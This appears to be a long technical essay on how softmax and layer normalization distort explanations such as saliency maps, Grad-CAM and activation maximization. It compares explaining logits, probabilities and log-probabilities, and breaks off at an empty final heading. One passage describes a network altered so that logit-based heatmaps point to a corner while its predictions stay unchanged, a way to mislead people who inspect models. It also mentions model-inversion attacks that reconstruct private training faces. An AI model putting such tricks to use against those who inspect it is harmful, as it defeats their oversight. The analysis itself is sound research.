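# How softmax and layer normalization distort explanations of individual output units

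## What output normalization does and what explanations measure

A neural network that classifies inputs has one output unit for each class, such as "albatross" or "fulmar". A language model has one for each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. To find out why a network gave a certain answer, researchers commonly pick one of these units and trace what raised or lowered its value. Two standard operations complicate this. Softmax converts the scores of all the units into probabilities that add up to one, so no probability can rise unless another falls. Layer normalization divides a whole vector of internal activity by one number computed from that vector, and language models apply it, or a close relative, just before they compute their output scores. An explanation of one unit can therefore reflect a change in another unit or in the shared divisor, which a reader may mistake for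 evidence about the unit under study.

### From an image to class probabilities

An image classifier starts from a grid of pixel values. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer below and produces feature maps, grids that record where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. Early maps respond to edges and colors, late ones to something more like beaks or wheels. A final linear layer takes the last features and computes, for each class, a weighted sum with that class's own weights. The sum is the class's logit, written z. It can be any real number, positive or negative. Softmax then exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

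pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose three classes have logits (2, 1, 0). The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, and for classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy. With tᵢ as the desired probability of class i, it is

L = −Σᵢ tᵢ log pᵢ

When exactly one class is correct, the loss reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

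The loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities. One can treat the logits as a classifier's real output and the probabilities as a convenient display of it, or treat the logits as a step toward the real output, the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, favor the second view because training compares the probabilities with the correct answers. They note that even the widely used loss function that accepts logits directly applies a softmax internally. Their argument seems right about training, but it is less clear that it settles what an explanation should be about. The final layer computes each logit from one class's weights alone, so someone who wants to know which features the network has tied to "albatross" has a reason to look at that class's logit.

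### From a token to next-token probabilities

Current language models are transformers, and they predict the next token from the ones so far. A lookup table, the embedding, first replaces each token with a vector, typically of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with two parts. Attention heads copy information from other positions in the text, and an MLP layer (a small ordinary network) processes each position separately. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization*, write out the computation of one block in the form now standard, which in simplified notation is

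h = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x′ = h + MLP(Norm(h))

Here x is the vector entering the block, x′ is the vector leaving it, and Norm is a normalization of the kind defined below. Each part of the block computes an output from a normalized copy of the vector and adds it to the original. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's embedding plus everything earlier heads and MLP layers have added.

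After the last block, the model normalizes the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector of weights per token. This produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into next-token probabilities.

Much of the appeal of transformers to interpretability researchers comes from their additive structure. If the path from the final residual stream to the logits were linear, each logit would split exactly into contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each MLP layer, but the final normalization makes that path nonlinear.

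### Layer normalization and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed the operation as a way to speed up training. For a vector x with n coordinates it computes a mean and a standard deviation,

μ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ

σ = √( (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)² + ε )

and then returns

LN(x)ᵢ = gᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

The gains gᵢ and biases bᵢ are learned during training and fixed afterward. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. It is absent from the original formula, but implementations usually include it. All units in the layer share the same μ and σ, which are recomputed for each input and, in a transformer, for each position in the text.

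Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the benefit came from the division and that subtracting the mean was dispensable. Their version, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square:

RMS(x) = √( (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ² )

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ xᵢ / RMS(x)

RMSNorm does not subtract the mean and, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), has no learned bias. Zhang and Sennrich found that it performed comparably to layer normalization on several tasks and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. Most open-weight language models released since 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), while classical vision transformers still use layer normalization.

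The numbers (2, 1, 0) can also be the coordinates of an internal vector. With all gains at 1 and biases at 0, layer normalization returns (1.22, 0, −1.22) and RMSNorm returns (1.55, 0.77, 0). If only the third coordinate changes, from 0 to −3, the mean becomes zero, so both operations return (0.93, 0.46, −1.39). The first coordinate is still 2, but its normalized value has fallen to 0.93, from 1.22 under layer normalization and 1.55 under RMSNorm.

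Layer normalization's division complicates explanations much more than its centering does. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, so a vector built up from many additions can still be split into them after centering. Elhage and colleagues use this to merge the centering, gains and biases into the neighboring weight matrices. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) shows when the centering can move into earlier linear layers, so that RMSNorm can replace layer normalization without changing the model's predictions. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that no linear transformation can replace the division in the finished model, because the divisor depends on the input. That divisor, σ or RMS(x), is the normalization scale, and it poses much the same problem in models with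 layer normalization and models with RMSNorm.

### Output coupling

Output coupling is any operation that makes one unit's value depend on other units in its layer, usually through a shared denominator. A test for it is to change one unit's input, hold a second unit's input fixed, and check whether the second unit's output changes. Softmax couples its outputs in this way. With logits (2, 1, 0), raising only the second logit to 2 lowers the first class's probability from 0.665 to 0.468, although the first logit is still 2.

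Layer normalization does its coupling further upstream, among the contributions that feed the outputs. Write the final residual stream as a sum of contributions c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ, merge the gains and the centering into the unembedding, and let wₖ be the resulting weight vector for token k. Leaving the bias aside, the logit is

zₖ = (wₖ·c₁ + wₖ·c₂ + … + wₖ·cₘ) / σ

Each term in the numerator comes from one component, but the σ in the denominator depends on all of them. Suppose c₂'s term for token k, wₖ·c₂, is zero. If c₂ grows and σ grows with it, the part of the logit that comes from c₁ still shrinks. A component's direct effect, the change in a logit when one removes the component and recomputes σ, therefore generally differs from its term in the sum. This problem also occurs before the last layer. Because every block normalizes the stream before reading it, each component affects nearly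 every later one through the scale, as Baroni and colleagues point out.

Some less common designs fit the same scheme. A cosine-similarity head scores each class by the angle between the feature vector and a class vector. This involves dividing by the feature vector's length, so it couples contributions much as RMSNorm does. Local response normalization, found in some older image networks, divides each unit's activity by a quantity computed from neighboring feature maps at the same location. Top-k activation keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. It has no denominator, but a unit's output can still drop to zero because another unit's value rose above its own.

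Two familiar operations do not couple units. One is the sigmoid, which many networks use in place of softmax when several labels can be true of one image:

qᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ))

Applying a sigmoid to each of the logits (2, 1, 0) gives 0.881, 0.731 and 0.500. These values need not add to one, and raising the second logit leaves the first value at 0.881. Batch normalization in a trained network also keeps units separate. During training, it standardizes each unit using that unit's mean and variance over a batch of examples, so it ties together examples rather than units. At inference, when the finished network is in use, stored averages replace the batch statistics. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, observe that the operation is then a linear transform of each activation, so anyone studying the network can fold it into the adjacent weights. They also objected to statistics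 computed within one example because these discard the absolute scale of the activations.

### The kinds of explanation

Gradient saliency takes the derivative of an output with respect to each pixel and maps the result, on the assumption that a large derivative marks an influential pixel. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map in a late convolutional layer to get a weight for that map, then sums the weighted maps into a coarse heatmap. Path methods such as Integrated Gradients accumulate gradients along a path from a neutral baseline, often a black image, to the input. Removal methods blur or delete parts of the input and measure how the output changes.

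Activation maximization searches for an input that maximizes a chosen unit's activation. When the unit represents a class, the result is a synthetic image of that class. In transformers, component attribution assigns each attention head or MLP layer a share of a logit, usually by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix. The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, showing which tokens would rank highest if the model stopped there.

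All of these need a single number to explain, or at least to read off. That number is the target. For the first class in the running example it could be

- the logit, 2;
- the probability, 0.665;
- the log-probability, −0.41;
- the logit difference from the second class, 1;
- the log-odds, 0.69, which is the logarithm of the class's probability divided by the probability of all the others together.

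Raise the second logit to 2, as before, and the first of these stays where it was while the other four fall.

### Two questions about one prediction

The choice of target partly determines whether an explanation addresses why a unit has its score or why the network chose that class over the others. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argue that most gradient-based explanation methods answer the first question, while users want an answer to the second. The answers can be quite different because a feature that raises one class's score may raise a competing class's score by as much or more.

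Philosophers and psychologists worked on a version of this distinction long before it came up for neural networks. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of that literature, people who ask why an event P happened are always asking why P happened rather than some other event Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. What counts as an answer depends on Q, which is called the foil. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) uses hiring as an example. One can ask why a firm hired a candidate rather than not hiring her, or why it hired her rather than another candidate. If both candidates had the required degree, the degree helps explain why the firm hired her at all, but not why it chose her over the other candidate.

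The hiring case maps fairly well onto the two kinds of output. A sigmoid unit compares a class with its absence, whereas softmax compares it with the other classes. With two classes, softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the logit difference, p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))). Wang and Wang conclude that explaining the single score of a yes-or-no classifier corresponds to explaining z₁ − z₂ in its two-unit version, and that neither logit is enough by itself. With a thousand classes there are 999 possible foils, and a method that explains one logit does not specify any of them. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) accordingly describes Grad-CAM as answering "Why P?".

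People probably don't always have a foil in mind, so some do ask the question that a map of one logit answers. For example, an engineer checking whether the "fulmar" unit responds to the bird or to the sea behind it is asking about that unit, not about other classes. But the word "evidence" is used for both kinds of question, and much of the disagreement among researchers in this area is about whether class evidence has to be measured against rival classes.

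Many users never choose between explaining the logit and explaining the probability. Wang and Wang note that most removal methods explain the probability, as did Integrated Gradients in its original form, while most other gradient-based methods explain the logit. But classifiers written in PyTorch, a common programming framework, usually output logits and leave softmax to the loss function, so popular explanation libraries often run Integrated Gradients on a logit. Two people can therefore apply the same method to the same photograph and get maps of different quantities, without being able to tell from the maps.

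## Probabilities that rise because rival classes fall

The derivative of softmax shows how strongly a class's probability responds to each logit. The logarithm of the softmax formula has two terms:

log p_c = z_c − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The second term, LogSumExp, has the derivative exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) with respect to zᵢ, which is just pᵢ. So log p_c changes at the rate 1 − p_c when the class's own logit rises and at the rate −pᵢ when a rival's does. A small change in p_c equals p_c times the change in its logarithm, which gives

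∂p_c/∂zᵢ = p_c (1[i = c] − pᵢ)

Here 1[i = c] is 1 if i is the class itself and 0 if i is a rival.

Raising a class's own logit raises its probability p_c at the rate p_c(1 − p_c). Raising a rival's logit lowers p_c at a rate equal to the product of the two classes' probabilities, so a more probable rival has a larger effect. With the logits (2, 1, 0), the first class's probability changes at rates of 0.223, −0.163 and −0.060 with respect to the three logits. These rates add up to zero, so lowering both rival logits by a tiny amount raises the first class's probability as much as raising its own logit by that amount.

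The same ambiguity appears with larger changes. Lowering the second logit from 1 to −1 raises the first probability from 0.665 to 0.844, and raising the first logit from 2 to 3 instead has exactly the same effect on it. Only the other two probabilities differ. The second and third classes get 0.042 and 0.114 in the first case, and these values are swapped in the second. Someone who sees only the first class's probability cannot tell whether the evidence for that class increased or the evidence for a rival decreased.

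### Images that maximize a class unit

The ambiguity matters a great deal for activation maximization, because the search can change any pixel and can increase a class's probability either by raising its own logit or by lowering those of its rivals. The procedure starts from a blank or random image and repeatedly moves it a small step along the gradient of the target with respect to the pixels, while the network's weights stay fixed.

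Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to a convolutional network that they had trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They searched for the image I that maximizes

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the class score (the logit) and the other term penalizes extreme pixel values. They chose the logit over the softmax probability because a search can raise the probability by lowering the scores of other classes, and they wanted it to concentrate on the class in question. They also tried the probability. The results were "not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation of their reasoning.

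Simonyan and colleagues describe that experiment in one sentence, without images, and its result has another possible explanation. A probability cannot exceed 1, so at the best image the penalty λ‖I‖² cannot exceed 1 either. A logit has no such limit, so with the same λ, a search for the highest probability would tend to produce a fainter picture than a search for the highest logit, whatever happened to the rival classes. The paper does not report whether λ was changed.

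Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also found that optimizing logits produced better-looking images than optimizing probabilities, using a different network, GoogLeNet, and better techniques for suppressing noise. They describe logits as the evidence for each class and probabilities as the likelihood of each class given the evidence. They agree that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely, but they call this only the "standard explanation" for the poor images. Their alternative explanation is that softmax is harder to optimize through.

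### A shared feature and a distinguishing one

A small linear example shows how suppressing rival classes would change a picture. Suppose a network takes an input with two features, x₁ and x₂, and has two classes, albatross and fulmar. The albatross logit is x₁ + x₂, with weights (1, 1), and the fulmar logit is x₁, with weights (1, 0). The first feature could be a hooked beak, which both birds have, and the second very long wings, which only the albatross has. The input's length is fixed at 1 because larger inputs would raise the logits without limit.

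The albatross logit is highest when the input points in the direction of its weights, (1, 1). The albatross probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, which is (x₁ + x₂) − x₁ = x₂, so it is highest when the input points in the direction (0, 1), which has no beak component.

| What the search maximizes | Best input | Albatross logit | Fulmar logit | Albatross probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
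| Albatross logit | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Albatross probability | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |

The second input has a lower albatross logit than the first, but its fulmar logit is lower by even more.

The result is stranger if the beak counts more for the fulmar than for the albatross. With fulmar weights of (2, 0), the albatross logit minus the fulmar logit is x₂ − x₁, and the input that maximizes the albatross probability is (−0.71, 0.71). The albatross logit is then 0, the fulmar logit is −1.41, and the albatross probability is 0.80. The search has made the beak feature negative, even though a beak still raises the albatross logit. This is the purest form of the case Simonyan and colleagues had in mind.

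The two-class example exaggerates this effect. If the fulmar weights are again (1, 0) and we add 998 unrelated classes whose logits are always zero, the beak helps, because it separates the albatross from nearly every other class. Among inputs of length 1, the one that maximizes the albatross's probability points almost exactly in the direction (1, 1). Among inputs of length 20, it is about (7.3, 18.6). At that length the two features are strong enough to rule out the unrelated classes, so most of the remaining gain comes from the difference from the fulmar. In a network with a thousand classes, a search for the highest probability should therefore neglect shared features mainly in its later stages, once a few similar classes hold most of the probability.

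### Which picture is better

Which direction to use depends on the question, since (1, 1) shows what the network associates with "albatross" and (0, 1) shows how it distinguishes an albatross from a fulmar. People judging image quality will probably prefer the image from (1, 1) because a bird with a beak is easier to recognize, but their preference isn't evidence that the image represents the network's decision more accurately.

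Maximizing a logit can also produce an image that excites a rival class. If the fulmar's weights are (3, 0), the ideal albatross input, (0.71, 0.71), has an albatross logit of 1.41 but a fulmar logit of 2.12, so the network would classify it as a fulmar. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) note that maximizing the "hartebeest" logit is likely to produce an image that also strongly activates "impala", a similar-looking antelope. Such an image may not show what is unique about the hartebeest unit. They prefer selective images, which excite one unit above all the others in its layer, and recommend maximizing the softmax value or its logarithm to get them. They add that neuroscientists also prefer selective stimuli when studying real neurons.

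Networks often assign an image made to maximize one class's logit to a different class. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) used two logit-maximizing methods to make class images, then checked how the same network classified them. The older method, by Olah and colleagues, builds the image out of waves of different frequencies. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the other, MACO, for larger networks. MACO fixes the strength of each frequency at its average in natural images and adjusts only the phases, which determine where edges and shapes fall. A ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to 21 percent of the images from the older method and 29 percent of those from MACO. The figures were 60 and 66 percent for a ConvNeXt, and 16 and 9 percent for a DenseNet.

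Shared features can explain only some of these failures. In the supplement to *VITAL*, the ResNet-50 classified MACO's image of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with a probability of 0.41. That fits the hartebeest pattern, but the second most probable class, at 0.20, was "coral reef". For MACO's tiger image, the second most probable class was "apiary". Görgün and colleagues attribute the misclassifications to irrelevant features in the images, which seems right for "coral reef" and "apiary".

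Accuracy also depends heavily on the settings. When Görgün and colleagues raised the resolution of the MACO images from 224 to 1,024 pixels, accuracy on the ResNet-50 fell to 2 percent. Fel and colleagues, using other networks and settings, tested their MACO images on six classifiers that hadn't been used to make them. Those classifiers assigned the images to the intended class 48 to 97 percent of the time. The low accuracies in *VITAL* therefore don't show how often images that maximize logits fail in general.

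### Are rivals or optimization to blame?

The gradients of the three possible targets help to separate the two explanations. Write ∇ for the derivative with respect to all the pixels. Then

∇log p_c = ∇z_c − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ

∇p_c = p_c ∇log p_c

The gradients of a class's probability and log-probability point in the same direction at every image, and without a penalty or prior, the same image maximizes both. If one of them produces better pictures, the cause must be the step length or the balance between the target and the penalty or prior that keeps the image natural. Both gradients include the gradients of the rival classes' logits, which the gradient of the target class's logit does not. So comparing probability with log-probability tests whether optimization explains a difference in the pictures, and comparing log-probability with the logit tests whether the rival classes do.

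The second comparison has a flaw. The gradient of the log-probability fades as the probability approaches 1, whereas the logit's gradient has no reason to, so the two targets differ in persistence as well as in their treatment of rivals. (The log-odds would make a better comparison, since it includes the rivals without fading.)

The factor p_c can be very small. At the start of a search among a thousand classes, the target class's probability may be around 0.001, which makes the gradient of the probability a thousandth as long as the gradient of the log-probability. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, suspected that this, rather than the rivals' logits, had caused the poor results with softmax. They maximized the log-probability in their own experiments and got nearly photorealistic images. This is weak evidence for the choice of log-probability, because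 they did not also try maximizing the logit or the probability, and they used a powerful image generator.

Olah and colleagues also replaced the probability with the LogSumExp form, which has the same optimum and is usually easier to optimize, but in their experience the images were no better. This is evidence that tiny gradients were not the whole problem. It doesn't show that the rival classes were responsible, because optimization could be difficult in other ways. For instance, the sum over all classes mixes a thousand gradients, and each may contain the high-frequency noise that is common in activation maximization. In that case both explanations would be partly right. The result is also reported only as an informal remark, without images or measurements.

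*DAM* (Tan, 2024) measured all three targets under one prior. The inputs were three-dimensional shapes made of 1,024 points, in 40 categories such as airplane and chair. The prior was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic shape over many small steps, and the classifier's gradient steered each step. The success rate in the table is the share of shapes that the classifier assigned to the intended class. FID measures the distance between the generated shapes and real ones, so lower is better. The last column scores how distinct and varied the shapes are, with a minimum of 1.

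| Target | Success rate | FID | Distinctness and variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 99.0% | 0.049 | 1.05 |
| Probability | 99.7% | 0.011 | 1.13 |
| Log-probability | 61.5% | 0.009 | 1.78 |

Tan describes the logit shapes as having more stray points and the probability shapes as malformed. If including rival classes ruined the results, the log-probability should have done badly too, since it also includes them. It did best on realism and variety, which favors the optimization explanation.

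The log-probability's far lower success rate is puzzling, however. At any given shape, its gradient is at least as long as the probability's, so with equal steering it should push at least as hard toward the class. Something else may have differed between the runs, and Tan does not report tuning the steering strength for each target. A weakly steered diffusion model also produces realistic, varied shapes, because it does so even without steering. This model received the class label as an input, so it could have produced a reasonable airplane without the classifier.

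For photographs, the nearest thing to a controlled test comes from Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*. They too used a classifier to steer a diffusion model, but with a setting τ that weakens the rivals' term:

z_c − log Σⱼ exp(τ zⱼ)

At τ = 1 this is the ordinary log-probability. At τ = 0 the sum is a constant and only the logit remains. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 improved FID from 6.20 to 5.62, 5.45 and 5.27. FID was 5.30 at τ = 0.3, about the same as at 0.5. The paper does not report a value for τ = 0.

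Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose each class is a round cloud of points, and all the clouds have the same spread. The gradient of a class's log-probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's center and the other classes' centers. Following it can lead away from all the clouds into empty space, which is a more general form of the problem with the beakless albatross. If the logit represents the log of the joint density of image and class, its gradient points straight at the class's center.

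But lowering τ affects more than the rival classes. Ma and colleagues show that with the ordinary log-probability, the classifier's gradient for a dog faded over the last 50 steps, while at τ = 0.5 it kept tracing the dog's outline. This is because the formula at τ = 0.5 keeps at least half of the gradient of the dog's own logit, however high the dog's probability is. The better images could therefore come from the weaker influence of rival classes, from steering that lasts longer or from stronger steering overall. FID measures how closely the images resemble photographs, not how well they show what the classifier has learned.

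Privacy attacks known as model inversion offer another comparison, in which the results can be checked against real images. Someone with access to a face classifier tries to reconstruct the face of a person in its training data by searching a face generator's outputs for one that the classifier assigns to that person. Earlier attacks minimized cross-entropy, which is equivalent to maximizing the log-probability. *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that maximizing the logit instead brings the reconstructions significantly closer to the private training images. This favors the rival explanation, and the result holds even with a strong generator, which might have been expected to make the log-probability work well.

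The logit's advantage is not consistent, though. *MIBench* (2024) compares several losses in an attack on a ResNet-152. The logit loss did best, with 94.5 percent accuracy, when the attack also used three networks trained to imitate the target. Without them, it reached 88.6 percent, and a loss based on hyperbolic distance did better. The benchmark presents all these losses as remedies for vanishing gradients, so researchers have not agreed on why the logit helps.

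No published study seems to have separated the two explanations properly. An experiment could do so by optimizing the logit, the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds from the same starting images with the same prior, tuning the step size and penalty for each, and recording the final logits of the target and its closest rivals. If rival suppression explains the poor images, images with a high probability should have unusually low rival logits and perhaps a mediocre target logit. Until such an experiment is done, it seems safest to treat rival suppression as a real property of the objective and its contribution to the poor images as unknown.

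### Why a strong prior changes the choice

Nguyen and colleagues (2016) offer an argument for the log-probability that does not depend on how the images look. Suppose the aim is to draw realistic images of class c. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of an image x given the class is proportional to the density of x among all natural images times the probability of the class given x:

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) p(c | x)

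Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

∇log p(x | c) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(c | x)

The final term is the gradient of the classifier's log-probability, which also depends on the rival classes. The logit is not quite the right term here, even if optimizing it produces good images. A generative model supplies the other term, which pulls the result toward natural images. Olah and colleagues similarly say that very strong regularization with a generative model fixes the problem with probabilities and can make them a very principled target.

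In the two-feature example, the prior would restore the beak because nearly all natural images of long-winged seabirds include one, even though the beak does not affect the classifier's probability when the fulmar is the only rival. But a viewer could then no longer tell whether the beak came from the classifier or from the prior. Olah and colleagues raise this concern about learned priors in general, and Fel and colleagues avoid such priors for the same reason.

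The argument also doesn't fully match the practice. Bayes' rule gives the two gradients equal weight, but Nguyen and colleagues found that separate weights worked better. In one version they gave the classifier's gradient a weight of 1 and the prior's 0.00001. The resulting images are impressive, but they are not samples from the distribution used to justify the target.

### What current methods maximize

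Most current tools maximize logits, often without giving a reason. The *Feature Visualization* documentation for Xplique, a popular software library, recommends removing the softmax before optimizing class units but doesn't explain why. Fel and colleagues maximize logits in MACO without arguing for that choice over probabilities. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) do give a reason in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. They split the softmax denominator into the target class's term and the other classes' terms, and point out that a probability may be high only because the other classes' terms are small. Simonyan and colleagues gave the same reason twelve years earlier, and Zhu and Cangelosi do not test their choice against maximizing probabilities.

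A minority of researchers has always preferred the log-probability. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a class prototype as the image that maximizes log p_c minus a penalty on the image's squared length. It reports that these images are typically mostly gray, with a few edges and patches of color in strategic places, and often look unnatural. Tan chose the log-probability because of the comparison above.

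The choice of target may matter less in practice than the restrictions on the image. Fel and colleagues removed parts of MACO one after another on a vision transformer. Removing the random cropping that MACO applies during the search raised the average logit from about 5 to 8, and also removing the added noise raised it to nearly 12. The images became less plausible each time. Published class images are therefore far from the logit's true maximum, and much of their appearance comes from the restrictions on the search.

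Instead of maximizing the unit, Görgün and colleagues record how strongly the network's internal features respond to 50 training photographs of a class, then adjust an image until its own responses have a similar distribution. The ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to 99.9 percent of the resulting images. The basic version of the method uses neither the class's logit nor its probability, so softmax cannot distort the image. For the same reason, two networks that differ only in their final-layer weights would get the same picture of an albatross.

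## Why a raw logit is not fixed by the model's predictions

Explaining a logit keeps the scores of other classes out of the target, but the model's predictions don't determine the logit's value. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so many different sets of logits produce exactly the same predictions. An explanation of a single logit depends on which of these sets the network happens to produce.

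### Adding the same function to every logit

Take a classifier with logits zᵢ(x), choose any function g(x) that assigns one number to each input, and build a second classifier with the logits

z̃ᵢ(x) = zᵢ(x) + g(x)

The function g is a common shift. It can vary from image to image, but for a given image it is the same for every class. Each exponential in the softmax formula gains a factor of exp(g), which cancels:

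p̃_c = exp(g) exp(z_c) / (exp(g) Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = p_c

The cross-entropy loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so it is also the same for every input and label. Two functions that agree everywhere have the same derivatives, so the gradient of the loss cannot change either. The earlier formula for the gradient of log p_c confirms this. With its sign reversed, it gives the gradient of the loss when c is the correct class:

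∇L = −∇z_c + Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ

The shift adds −∇g to the first term and Σⱼ pⱼ ∇g to the second. Since the probabilities sum to one, the additions cancel. The gradient of a single logit has no second term, so the shift remains:

∇z̃_c = ∇z_c + ∇g

For any pattern a of weights over the pixels, choosing g(x) = a·x adds exactly that pattern to the gradient map of every class.

In the two-bird network from the previous section, the albatross logit was x₁ + x₂ and the fulmar logit was x₁, where x₁ represented a hooked beak and x₂ very long wings. Adding g = −x₁ to both logits turns them into x₂ and 0. Adding g = −3x₁ instead turns them into x₂ − 2x₁ and −2x₁. All three networks give the same probabilities for every input, but a hooked beak raises the albatross logit in the original, has no effect on it after the first shift and lowers it after the second. The input of length 1 that maximizes the albatross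 logit is (0.71, 0.71) in the original, (0, 1) after the first shift and (−0.89, 0.45) after the second.

### The argument against single logits

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, draw a strong conclusion from this. Their argument has roughly the following steps:

1. Adding g to every logit does not change p(y|x), the probability of each class given the input.
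2. It can change the gradient of each logit in any way at all.
3. The class probabilities therefore do not determine the gradient of a single logit.
4. An explanation of a classifier should reflect how it assigns class probabilities.
5. Single logits and their gradients are therefore "meaningless on their own".

The argument is algebra up to the claim about what an explanation should reflect. Srinivas and Fleuret don't argue for that claim at length, but treat p(y|x) as the thing to interpret. Showing that a logit's gradient could be unrelated to the predictions also doesn't show that it is unrelated in networks people actually train. They recognize this, and spend most of their paper asking why the gradients of ordinary networks look so sensible if they could have been anything.

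The problem is not limited to plain gradients. HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, multiplies each late feature by its own gradient, position by position. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) shows that one can add an arbitrary matrix to the HiResCAM maps of all classes without affecting the predictions. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) makes the same point about class activation maps, where a constant added to one feature's weights for every class makes that feature brighter in the map. *How to Probe* (2025) compares probes, small classifiers on top of a frozen network, that agree on every prediction and every loss value but produce very different attribution maps. (The difference between two logits does not have this problem, because g cancels, and neither does a sigmoid unit, whose probability changes whenever its logit does.)

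### A heatmap that moves to the corner

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built a common shift into a real network. They started from VGG19, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. Its last pooling layer holds a coarse grid of features with many channels at each position. They summed the activations of all channels at the top-left position, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit:

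t = 10 Σₖ A₀₀ₖ

Here A₀₀ₖ is the activation of channel k at that position. The change required no retraining, and the altered network makes the same predictions as the original.

Lerma and Lucas then used Grad-CAM to locate a soccer ball in a photograph. The altered network's map moved to the upper left corner when the target was the logit, but did not change when the target was the probability. When they asked for the class "maze" instead, the altered network's logit map stayed in the corner, while the other maps highlighted lines drawn on the grass. A photograph of a dog gave the same result.

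Three examples are enough here because the algebra guarantees that the probability maps stay the same, but it doesn't guarantee that the logit maps move to the corner. Standard Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, so the shift adds the same amount to every channel's weight. That should brighten each position in proportion to its total activation, wherever it is in the picture. HiResCAM weights the gradient position by position, which would put the extra heat in the corner. Lerma and Lucas do not discuss this, and their implementation may differ from the standard one.

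Further training would not remove the added connection, because the loss does not depend on t. Lerma and Lucas point out that even if the original and altered networks were both trained from scratch, starting from the same weights, they would end with the same weights. Someone could therefore put an altered model in a public repository, and users who checked only its predictions would find nothing wrong. Lerma and Lucas contrast the altered VGG19, whose predictions do not depend on the added connection, with a network that recognizes horses by a watermark in the photographs. A heatmap that highlights the watermark is correct, because that network's predictions depend on it.

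### The case for explaining probabilities

In their earlier comparison of the two targets, Lerma and Lucas give a more general argument for the probability. They ask how well each target's gradient captures the effect of an input or hidden unit on the loss. If c is the correct class, then L = −log p_c, so the gradient of the loss is −∇p_c / p_c. The gradient of that one probability is therefore all one needs, whereas with logits one would need the gradient of every class's logit. (Their equation 18 restates the relation with a misplaced minus sign, equating the derivative of p_c with that of −exp(L). The probability is exp(−L), so the two derivatives that match are those of p_c and exp(−L). The argument is unaffected.)

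The two targets differ most for a unit that raises all the logits equally. Such a unit can raise the logits by any amount without changing any probability. If a network has two such units, the first might look more important after one training run and the second after another, although neither affects any prediction.

Lerma and Lucas make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. When p_c is close to 1, its gradient is almost zero, so the logit may work better. Integrated Gradients and other path methods also use inputs where the network is less certain, so this affects them less.

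They suggest the log-probability as a third option, but it rarely made a noticeable difference in preliminary tests. This is expected for Grad-CAM, because the gradients of p_c and log p_c at any one input differ only in length, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference. Path-based methods combine gradients from several steps, and p_c changes between steps, so the two targets weight the steps differently. This may be why the choice made a visible difference for RSI Grad-CAM, which is path-based. The same reasoning suggests that a small gradient need not spoil a Grad-CAM map unless it is so small that rounding errors dominate.

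*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) also uses the negative log-probability as its target instead of the logit, but does so for consistency with a theory of training.

### Do identical predictions require identical explanations?

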